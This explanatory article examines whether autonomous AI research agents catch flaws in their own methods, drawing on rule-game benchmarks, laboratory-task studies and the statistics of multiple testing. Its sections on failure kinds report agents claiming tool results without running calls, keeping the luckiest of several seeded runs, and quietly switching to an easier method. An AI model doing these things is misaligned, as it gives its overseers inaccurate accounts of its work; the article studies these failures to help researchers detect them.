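# Whether autonomous AI agents can detect flaws in their own methods of investigation

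## What an agent's investigation consists of, and how its method can be wrong

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. An agent with a research question and a computer can run a whole investigation this way. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, interprets the output and writes up a conclusion.

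Any investigation can produce a method artefact, a result that comes from the method and not from the thing under study. A thermometer that reads two degrees high will show fevers in healthy people, and nothing in the readings marks them as false. Human researchers rely on control experiments, replications and sceptical colleagues to catch artefacts. An agent that works alone has only its own checks, so the reliability of its findings depends largely on whether it can tell when its method has produced the result.

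Agents already do enough research for flaws in their methods to matter. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on 100 problems from published science without human help. They took each problem through six stages, from planning to reviewing their own report, in an average of 92.3 steps. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), a pipeline of agents attempted to develop four machine-learning ideas. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that, after people helped tone down its claims, passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for work with AI first authors.

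### The agent loop

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model produces text. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies tools (functions the model can call, such as "run this command" or "read this file"), keeps the files and controls when the loop ends. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop formally. At step t, the agent is in a state sₜ = (P, hₜ), where P is the task prompt and hₜ is the history of every earlier action, tool output and observation. The model and the harness together determine the next action aₜ from that state. The environment returns an observation, the harness appends it to the history, and the cycle repeats.

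When an agent checks its own work, the history is nearly all it has to go on, apart from any files it reopens. The model's context window, the maximum text it can take in and produce in one call, limits how long that history can grow. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. Harnesses therefore have to manage the context. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI learned some of its strategies for the loop from users' bug reports.

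These limits can affect the research itself. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent set its own hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) instead of looking up the ones in the plan. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as its context limit approached, so engineers added context resets to the harness. An investigation that ends early for such a reason includes fewer tests, and a reader of the report could not tell why.

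How much the harness matters is not settled. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in task success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the harness. But they compared just two harnesses, which differed in little besides how the model expresses an action, so the small effect is not very surprising.

### One investigation, choice by choice

Suppose someone gives an agent the ordinary task of finding out whether a new learning-rate schedule makes a small language model train faster. The schedule controls how much each training step changes the model.

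The agent must first decide what "faster" means. It chooses lower loss, meaning lower prediction error, after 1,000 steps. Every later result measures only that, so a schedule that starts fast and finishes badly would be judged faster. Next the agent needs a baseline. It runs the old schedule at its default settings but tunes the new one over several tries, so the comparison favors the new schedule from the start.

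When its code hits a time limit, an agent might cut the training data to a tenth and carry on. Trehan and Chopra saw a more drastic change. Their plan combined two published techniques for planning inside a learned model of an environment. Training stalled with 1% of its steps complete, and the coding agent rewrote the script around a simpler, standard method, on the grounds that it would be more efficient. Any result after that concerned a different hypothesis from the one in the plan.

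In the invented case, the shortened run finishes. The new schedule reaches a loss of 3.28 and the old one 3.30. The agent has run each schedule once, and it treats the gap as an improvement. It uses the new schedule as the starting point for its next four experiments. Its final report includes the winning recipe and leaves out three variants that did worse.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on those last steps. It analysed the logs of 119 existing runs, where a log is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs. Eight of the runs came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In those eight runs, 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the run's best result so far. Agents misread the others because running the same configuration twice changed the loss by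 more than most changes of configuration did. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

Eight runs of one contest are a small sample. On a second benchmark, in chip design, 29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real, compared with 31% of the experiments on which they had stated no verdict, so their verdicts there were no guide to which changes helped. Keeping a harmless change that brings no improvement does little damage to the final recipe, but the agent's explanation of why the recipe works is still wrong if it credits that change.

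### Four kinds of failure

Agents can get research wrong in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest failure is a crash, in which the run stops without a result. Crashes seldom mislead anyone because they produce no answer. They become dangerous when the agent works around them by switching to an easier method, as in Trehan and Chopra's case, because the run can then produce a misleading result.

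A false report is an account of work that the agent did not do. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) checked the logs of 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 0 to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results without having executed any call. Much of this came from a rule in the harness. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness took the answer and never ran the call. A harness with a different rule would have executed those calls. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

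A method that cannot support the conclusion is harder to detect, because the agent did the work and reported it honestly. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote a software test to expose a known bug. The agents could see whether their test failed on the buggy code, as it should, and 722 submitted tests did. The experimenters then applied the real repair, which the agents had never seen. A good test should pass on the repaired code but still fail if the buggy code is changed in some unrelated way. Only 28.8% of the 722 tests met both conditions and gave the same verdict when repeated. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. The agents were small models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones would presumably do better, but for a model of any size, a test that fails on buggy code has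 not necessarily found the bug.

An agent can take an unsound step and still keep the error out of its conclusion. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analyses that include points where the evidence should stop them from continuing. Expert reviewers estimated that the final reports acted on invalid evidence at 47% of these points, with a wide interval of 31 to 61%. In a sample of 32 cases where the agent took the wrong route, 17 reports contained a forbidden conclusion or recommendation. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid figure or found a substitute that the reviewers accepted.

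Finally, an agent can run many sound analyses and report only the one with the best result. The code for that analysis may be entirely correct. The flaw is in how the analysis was chosen, which a reader who sees only that analysis cannot detect. Shi and colleagues looked for rule-breaking in runs where agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. They counted four instances by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the tasks where any agent broke the rules. In three of the four, the agent had rerun one recipe with different random seeds and kept the run that scored best by chance.

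A correct final answer can hide all of these except a crash that ends the run. An agent can invent a number that happens to be right, a bad query can return the right row, and the best of ten lucky runs can point in the true direction. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tried to measure how often an invalid computation lies behind a correct answer. They gave one small model 100 database questions under three styles of prompt and checked each query against a reference query for the wrong filter, join or grouping. Between 45.8% and 59.1% of the correct answers came from an invalid computation. The model got only 20 to 24 questions right per style, so these percentages represent 11, 13 and 11 answers, which are enough to show that the problem exists but too few to show how common it is.

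*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown of accuracy for agents that run a simulator and then pick from a set of answers. Let p be the chance that the agent's own simulations printed the right value, s the chance that the agent then saw it, and c the chance that it then chose it. Accuracy is psc plus the chance that the agent answers correctly without ever seeing the right value. Those correct answers are guesses and nearest-option picks, which an ordinary accuracy score counts as successes.

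### Three abilities

To say that an agent can "detect a flaw in its own method" is to credit it with three abilities that can come apart.

The first is noticing that something is wrong. In the learning-rate example, the agent might rerun the old schedule and get 3.26, where it got 3.30 before. These two runs of the same schedule differ by more than the old and new schedules did. An agent may print the new number and move on without commenting on it.

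If the agent notices a discrepancy, it still has to attribute it to the method rather than to the system under study. Here the correct diagnosis is that single runs are too noisy to compare, but the agent might conclude that the old schedule is unstable and report the instability as a discovery.

The agent then has to change something, by running more seeds or withdrawing the claim. This is a separate ability because an agent can diagnose a flaw correctly and do nothing about it. Fei and colleagues use a similar division (recognising limits, judging results, changing the plan). In the most common failure across their 800 runs, the agent wrote down a critical flaw and then reported its conclusion unrevised.

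Ríos-García and colleagues roughly measured the first and last of these. In a sample of traces from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, agents gathered a piece of evidence and proceeded without using it in 68% of traces, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. I would not read the 68% as a rate of flawed research, because the figure was highest, at 82%, for routine workflows, where the agents performed best. Someone following a fixed procedure can ignore many readings without harm. The figure was 60% for tasks that involved testing competing hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is more worrying.

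### Scoring the answer and scoring the process

Outcome scoring compares an agent's final answer with a reference or tests its final product. Process scoring examines the log to see how the agent reached its result. Most benchmarks score outcomes because this takes little work and the scores are hard to dispute.

Scoring only an agent's final answer doesn't measure whether it can notice a problem, attribute it to its method, or change what it does in response. Suppose four agents all submit the correct answer about the learning-rate schedule. The first designed its experiment well from the start. The second ran too few seeds, noticed the problem and fixed it. The third noticed the same problem but left it alone, and the fourth never checked for problems. All four get full marks. A fifth agent finds that its runs are too noisy to settle the question and reports that. It scores zero, even though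 it showed all three abilities.

Adding a process score does not by itself fix this. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) combines programmatic checks of the result with a rubric for how well the agent conducted and communicated its research. But the rubric counts only if the result passes every check; otherwise the final score is zero. Under that rule, an agent that rightly withdrew its result would score the same as one that made its result up.

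Process scores pick up differences that outcome scores miss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, compared seven models over 756 runs on research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro finished with nearly the same average result, 0.663 and 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini-3.1-Pro was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). But the recovery measure tracks whether the task's score rose again after a drop, so it would not distinguish an agent that understood the cause of the drop from one that found a fix by chance.

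Shi and colleagues get closer, since their method uses no outcome score and credits only claims that an executed action confirms. But one of their measures is the share of experiments whose result the agent read and judged without later withdrawing it because of a bug, a confound or a misreading. An agent that catches a flaw in its own experiment therefore scores lower on that measure, which is defensible for rewarding experiments that work but backwards for testing whether agents catch their mistakes.

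Another language model usually does the scoring. Yan and colleagues tested whether such a model's rating of the log helped predict which software tests were actually good, beyond what the visible outcome and the cost of the run already predicted. Ratings from four smaller models added nothing detectable. Ratings from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a good test above a bad one, by 0.050. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how many tests it had run, gave most of the same gain. When the larger model was also told the visible outcome, the AUC of its ratings, taken alone, rose by 0.103, about twice what its reading of the log had added. Its ratings then partly reflected how the run ended.

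## How an agent's choice of tests shapes what it concludes

An agent reviewing its own work mostly reads results it chose to collect. If each of its tests would have come out the same way whether its explanation was right or wrong, nothing in the history conflicts with the conclusion, and careful reading will not reveal a flaw. The agent's chance of catching a mistake therefore depends partly on its earlier choice of tests.

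### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic experiment on this problem in 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed triples of their own, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

People who see 2-4-6 tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers rising by two", and then try triples like 8-10-12 that fit the guess. The answer is yes, but it would be yes under the real rule too. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a test. Call the guess G and the real rule R. After each answer, the odds between them change like this:

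new odds of G against R = old odds × P(answer | G) / P(answer | R)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For 8-10-12, a yes is certain under both G and R, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who starts out thinking G four times as likely as R should still think so after a hundred tests of this kind. If they then try 1-2-3, the answer must be no under G and yes under R. The experimenter answers yes, so the ratio is 0 and this single test refutes G.

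The 8-10-12 test has some value against other rivals, since a yes rules out "single-digit numbers". A triple outside the guess can be useless, because 6-4-2, for example, gets a no under both G and R. A test helps only if the remaining explanations predict different answers.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Of 29 participants, six named the right rule at their first attempt and 21 eventually named it. Those six had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among participants whose first answer was wrong.

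Many method artefacts have the same structure as the 2-4-6 task. Suppose an investigator using the thermometer that reads two degrees high believes that a drug causes fever. Every patient on the drug will have a high reading, no matter how many the investigator measures. The true rule is broader than the guess, because everyone has a high reading on this thermometer. To find that out, the investigator has to measure someone who has not taken the drug. This is a negative control, a test on material where the effect should be absent.

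The learning-rate example works the same way, except that the results are noisy. An agent that believes in its new schedule can run a dozen variants of it and get a good loss each time, but it would be about as likely to get those results if the schedule made no difference. To distinguish the two explanations, the agent needs to rerun the old schedule, because they predict different losses for it.

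### Which tests can refute which guesses

It would be easy to conclude that a good investigator always looks for counterexamples outside the guess. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that this is wrong. They called a test positive if the triple fits the current guess and negative if it does not, and pointed out that a positive test can also refute a guess, provided the guess is too broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the possible relations between guess and rule, which look like this in terms of number triples:

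| Relation | Guess | Hidden rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess too narrow | even numbers rising by two | rising numbers | negative only: 1-2-3 gets a yes |
| Guess too broad | rising numbers | even numbers rising by two | positive only: 1-2-3 gets a no |
| Partial overlap | even numbers | rising numbers | positive (6-4-2 gets a no) or negative (1-2-3 gets a yes) |
| Nothing in common | falling numbers | rising numbers | positive (6-4-2 gets a no) or negative (1-2-3 gets a yes) |
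| Identical | rising numbers | rising numbers | none |

The same triple, 1-2-3, is the decisive negative test in the top row and the decisive positive test in the row below. An investigator cannot tell which row applies without knowing the rule. Positive testing is therefore a reasonable habit, but it fails badly in one situation, when the guess is too narrow. The investigator with the faulty thermometer is in that situation.

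### Language models at the rule game

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a game for language models. Each game starts with one triple that fits a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess at the rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits. It is never told whether its guess is right, so it can keep a wrong guess to the end.

The researchers picked opening triples that each fit four rules. For example, (−9, 55, −71) consists of odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. Each of those rules was the hidden one in some of the 80 test games, so a model could rarely win on its first guess. To see how models chose their tests, the researchers had another model translate each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the next triple the model tested. They counted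 the triple as compatible if it fit the guess and incompatible if it did not. They measured confirmation bias as the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, so a lower ratio means a stronger bias.

They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think-in-Opposites", the player must pick one feature of the last example and build a triple that is opposite in that respect. In "Dual-Goal", triples that fit the rule are called DAX and those that don't are called MED, and the player must describe both groups, so a triple that breaks the rule is also an example of something the player is looking for.

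The study tested eight models but counts them as eleven because three played both with and without extended reasoning (a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers).

| Model | Extended reasoning | Success, standard prompt | Incompatible-to-compatible ratio, standard prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 8% |
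| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 58% |
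| Gemini-2.5-Pro | on | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 78% |

Under the standard prompt, every model ran more tests compatible with its guess than incompatible ones. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning tried about seven compatible triples for each incompatible one. GPT-4o was perhaps the most extreme case. It solved nine of the 80 games, all with its opening guess, before it had run any test. In the other 71 games, it never found the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

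Extended reasoning made the three Qwen3 models more successful, even though a much smaller proportion of their tests looked for counterexamples when it was on. The models may have drawn better conclusions from the same sort of evidence, or kept going long enough to find harder rules, but the experiment does not settle which. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that longer reasoning will by itself make an agent challenge its own method.

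Asking for counterexamples helped some models. Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, figures that match the six configurations with extended reasoning, averaged over both prompts. Without extended reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it from 19% to 13%. A model that answers immediately may have trouble keeping track of two rules.

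Longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation for why the prompts helped. Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal, but Qwen3-14B wrote almost exactly as much as before, and its success rate still rose from 34% to 58% while its ratio doubled. More disconfirming tests cannot be the whole explanation either, because QwQ-32B gained nine points from Think-in-Opposites with almost no change in its ratio.

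The link between the ratio and success is also less consistent within a model than across models. Under the standard prompt, four of the six configurations with extended reasoning had a higher ratio in the games they solved than in the games they failed, but the two smallest Qwen3 models had a lower one. The prompt experiment is therefore better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the instructions while keeping the model the same.

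### Training the habit in

Deployed agents will not always be prompted to think in opposites, so Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could make the habit permanent. They collected the tests that a teacher model proposed under Think-in-Opposites and trained a model to propose the same tests under the standard prompt. The training data included games that the teacher had lost, because the aim was to teach how to pick tests, not how to name rules.

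A model trained on its own prompted behaviour did about as well on new rules as it had with the prompt. The largest gain came when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned from the 32-billion-parameter version, which almost tripled its success and more than doubled its ratio. Part of this gain came from having a stronger teacher, because learning from the larger model's unprompted games also helped.

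The habit also carried over to the Blicket test, a puzzle developmental psychologists designed for children. The player puts objects on a machine and must work out which ones turn it on and by what rule. Models trained only on number triples did better than untrained ones, but not as well as models given the Think-in-Opposites prompt for the new task.

The researchers then tested the models on competition mathematics, telling them when an answer was wrong and letting them retry up to five times. After the training, the small model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33%, and 40% of a second set, up from 30%. The larger model improved by seven points on the first set and two on the second, but neither change was statistically significant.

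These maths results do not yet show that an agent can learn to catch its own errors. Someone told the model that its answer was wrong, which an agent working alone would have to find out for itself. The comparison was also with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on ordinary games, so extra training of any kind might account for part of the gain. Training an agent to judge finished work is also a different problem from training it to pick tests.

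### Games in which the guess is too narrow

The ratio in *Failing to Falsify* treats incompatible tests as better than compatible ones, but Klayman and Ha argue that which kind is better depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this argument and reply that their hidden rules are mostly broad. However, at least one rule, "all three numbers end in 1", is narrow. A model that guesses "all odd" has guessed too broadly, and only a compatible test, such as 3-5-7, can refute that guess.

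*FALSIFYBENCH* avoids this difficulty by using games in which the first guess is usually too narrow. It replaces numbers with words, partly because language models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task in training. For example, the player might see three vertebrates ("pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis") when the hidden category is "animal". A natural first guess is "vertebrates" or something narrower, and testing more vertebrates will always get a yes. To make progress, the player has to test something that isn't a vertebrate, such as a beetle. Each of 12 models played 100 such games of up to 20 turns and could submit a guess at any point.

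GPT-5.2-Chat found the category most often, in 75% of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among the models that answer without extended reasoning, with 41%. GPT-5-Nano reached only 12% even with extended reasoning. The newest models tested, which also included GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-9B, already have successors, so 75% is a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do now.

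Models differed greatly in their share of positive tests, which was 66 to 82% for the models without extended reasoning but 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share tended to succeed less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). Using a regression over all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models, Bertolazzi and colleagues also estimated that the odds of success in a game of only positive tests were about one-sixtieth of the odds in a game with none.

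Jhaveri and colleagues switched extended reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and found that the models tested against their guesses less often with it on. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that reasoning models did so more often, but they compared different models, most of them newer, which also differ in training and size. The two findings are therefore compatible. Good testing habits may come from how developers train a model rather than from the extra reasoning itself.

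The same model also acted as the experimenter, answering yes or no, so its mistakes could have misled the player. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check the answers to one test and one guess from each game. Most models answered correctly in 85 to 95% of the checked cases, and players were about as likely to succeed in games with an error as in games without one.

A further analysis looked at whether each test refuted the player's current guess, given how that guess related to the rule. GPT-5-Mini classified the guesses. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, with 59% of its tests refuting its guess, compared with just under 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat. But refuting a guess only helps if the player can then think of a better one, and GPT-5.2-Chat won more games.

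In failed games, guesses overlapped only partly with the true category more often than in successful ones, which suggests that the player had moved to an overlapping category when it should have moved to a broader one. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. A player can test sensibly while considering the wrong kind of explanation. Similarly, an agent that never considers its own measurement as a possible cause of its results will not design a test of it, however willing it is to look for counterexamples.

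### Agents with laboratory tasks

Rule games have one right answer and free, noiseless tests. An agent can go wrong in many more ways in research, where experiments can be expensive and choices accumulate over repeated rounds of data analysis. In the largest study of how agents treat evidence in tasks closer to research, Ríos-García and colleagues collected more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks were procedural, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the layout of a resistor network or the structure of a molecule from its spectra.

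The researchers studied the reasoning in a sample of roughly 620 logs, all from a harness in which the model writes out its thoughts between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each log in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. In a second pass, it linked steps, for example a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. A program then searched the resulting graphs for set patterns, such as untested claims (hypotheses with no link to any test) and ignored evidence (evidence that no later step draws on).

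Untested claims appeared in 53% of the logs, and in 63% of the logs from tasks where the agent had to infer something hidden. Only 7% included a hypothesis that the agent had checked with several independent tests. A pattern closer to Wason's, in which the agent commits to a hypothesis with only supporting evidence, was fairly rare, at 6 to 13% depending on the model. In these tasks, agents left claims untested more often than they ran one-sided tests.

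An agent can run a test that refutes its hypothesis and still keep the hypothesis. In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and had settled on an isopropyl ester. It simulated the spectrum for that structure and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real data had three. The agent wrote that the molecule therefore was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it remarked that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. It had run the right test and read the result correctly, but then blamed the simulation for a mismatch caused by its own hypothesis.

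The study's headline figure of 68% is the share of logs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, so it is less bad than it sounds. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to ignore evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best results and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its logs, while GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest performer, did so in 35%. Rates of revision after a refutation match performance better, at 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. But these rates for individual models are unreliable, because elsewhere in the same appendix Ríos-García and colleagues put ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and revision at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

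The labelling method probably inflates the 68% as well. Evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, and the labelling model was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. The scheme also had no link that ran directly from a result to the next test. An agent that lists a folder, sees the file it needs and opens it without comment could therefore count as having ignored the listing. This may be one reason the rate was highest for procedural tasks.

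Three experts reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels in 25 logs and agreed with 95.7% of them. This supports the labels the model assigned, but reviewers shown a set of links can easily overlook a missing one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under study, so it graded some of its own logs.

### Starting from someone else's reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better context could keep an agent from failing. They took logs of earlier successful and failed runs and placed either the first one or two steps or nearly the whole run in a new agent's history before it began. The harness reran the logged tool calls so that the agent continued from a real intermediate state, and the agent was not told that the earlier steps came from another run.

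In the procedural task of training a model to predict material properties, giving agents just one or two steps from a successful run raised their performance above the baseline. Identifying ions and molecules was harder, and agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps of a successful run.

The failed runs matter more for self-correction. Agents identifying ions or molecules succeeded at most 12% of the time when their history contained most of a failed run, although the researchers had picked tasks that agents normally solved in 20 to 80% of attempts. In the property-prediction task, success stayed at 40% or above. An agent that takes over a flawed line of reasoning evidently has great difficulty abandoning it, even when it has the evidence to do so. In the ion task, some agents may also have had too little solution left for the right test, because the volume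 is limited and repeating a failed run's experiments uses it up. That would not explain the result for molecules, since spectra do not run out.

### The model and the harness

If agents choose and use tests poorly, developers could try to improve either the model or the harness around it. Ríos-García and colleagues argue for improving the model because reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, while the harness accounted for 1.5%. The domain and scope of the task accounted for another 30.1%. They calculated these shares by giving each model a set of questions in every domain, estimating its knowledge and reasoning ability from the answers, and fitting a statistical model that predicted success from those estimates, the task, the harness and the level of detail in the tool descriptions.

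The harness figure hides very large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at building a catalyst surface in the harness that has the model write its thoughts and actions as plain text, but always succeeded in the one that uses structured tool calls. Its property prediction score was 0 in the first harness and 0.80 in the second. Formatting explains part of the gap, since 41% of this model's logs contained malformed responses. None of the eight statistical models that the researchers compared allowed the effect of the harness to differ between language models, so a harness that severely impairs one model and barely affects the other two looks almost irrelevant on average.

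The 41.4% figure also calls for caution. The study included only three language models, so its estimate of reasoning ability cannot be cleanly separated from the other differences between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have replaced all three and may ignore evidence or revise beliefs at different rates. Bertolazzi and colleagues class GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model, so Science News is not quite right that agents built on reasoning models have yet to be tested on this benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B came second in their word games but did poorly in the laboratory tasks. This suggests that skill at testing guesses in a simple game is little guarantee of success when a model also has to operate tools, although the model's formatting errors make the comparison uncertain.

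Ríos-García and colleagues tested two minimal harnesses, neither of which told the agent to look for a result that would prove it wrong. This is too little evidence for their inference that work on the harness alone cannot repair the way agents reason. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to look for such a result raised success by 14 points in the number game, but nobody has yet shown whether this would also raise success for an agent with a microscope.

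## How repeated analysis and selective reporting shape the result

An agent can run tests that might well refute its hypothesis and still reach an unsupported conclusion by running many of them and reporting only the best result. Some results look good by chance, and each extra analysis makes finding one more likely. Human researchers have the same problem, but a person may need days to try a handful of analyses, while an agent can fit a hundred statistical models in about 15 minutes.

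### The arithmetic of many tests

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one when there is no real effect. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With k independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95^k, so

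P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^k

When no real effect exists and each independent test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Someone who reads only about the one significant test out of 20 will assume an error rate of 5%.

Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. When there is no effect, a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) averages zero. But the highest of 100 independent z-scores averages about 2.5, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance.

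The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but analyses of the same dataset rarely are. If an agent fits 20 models that differ only in minor control variables, the models will mostly give the same result. If all 20 always agree, the chance of a false positive is still 5%. If they fall into four independent groups whose members always agree, it is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Correlated analyses therefore inflate the error rate less than independent ones, but the inflation is greater when an agent varies its outcome measure, sample and statistical method, because the results are then less correlated.

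### One test out of many possible ones

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that even a researcher who runs a single test can have an inflated error rate, so counting tests does not always reveal the problem. They distinguished four procedures, using y for the data, T for the test and φ for choices such as which people to exclude and which groups to compare.

| Procedure | Notation | What the researcher does |
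|---|---|---|
| Single test | T(y) | runs the one test there is |
| Preregistered test | T(y; φ) | fixes the choices before seeing the data |
| Data-dependent test | T(y; φ(y)) | runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | runs many tests and reports the best |

Suppose a researcher looks at the average apparent effect in men and in women, two equally large groups, and tests only the group where it is larger. This single test is significant whenever a test of either group would have been, so if there is no real effect, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With five groups, it would be 23%.

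One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colors, but a pattern in either one alone would also have fit their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle and compared it with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed them, but pointed out that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that each choice can seem like the only sensible one to someone who sees only one dataset.

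Gelman returned to the defence "I only did one comparison" in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). A researcher who makes only one comparison still has a multiple-comparisons problem if the data influenced the choice of comparison. Choices made while cleaning the data contribute to this problem just as much as choices about the test.

The objection depends on a claim about what researchers would have done with different data. Nobody can check that claim for a human researcher, but evaluators can check it for an agent by giving a fresh copy of the agent different data and seeing what it does.

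These problems matter less when the effect is large. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Forking paths are unlikely to mislead an agent that finds a tenfold speed-up. The risk was much higher in the nanoGPT speedrun, where the agents' gains were small and their runs were noisy.

### Choosing each analysis after seeing the last

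Agents use each result to decide what to try next, which can bias the final result even if every step is reasonable.

Suppose an agent runs an analysis with ten choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to control for income. It starts with the first option for every choice. For each choice, switching to the other option moves the estimate up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The agent tries each switch and keeps it if the estimate goes up. On average, half the switches raise the estimate, so the agent ends up 0.05 above where it started. If it had made each choice by tossing a coin, the average change would have been zero.

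A critic who examined the ten choices one at a time would find nothing to object to, since both options were defensible each time. The agent ran only 11 analyses, but ten choices between two options make 1,024 possible combinations. If the shifts from each choice add up, the agent has found the highest result among all 1,024, so correcting its p-value for 11 tests would correct for far too few.

The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this works poorly for studies that use a language model in their analysis. The model is always available, so a researcher can run the analysis, see the result and revise the analysis straight away. Similarly, an agent that has the dataset from the start can write a plan after looking at the data,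 and the plan will read the same as one written before.

### Opposed beliefs and the same data

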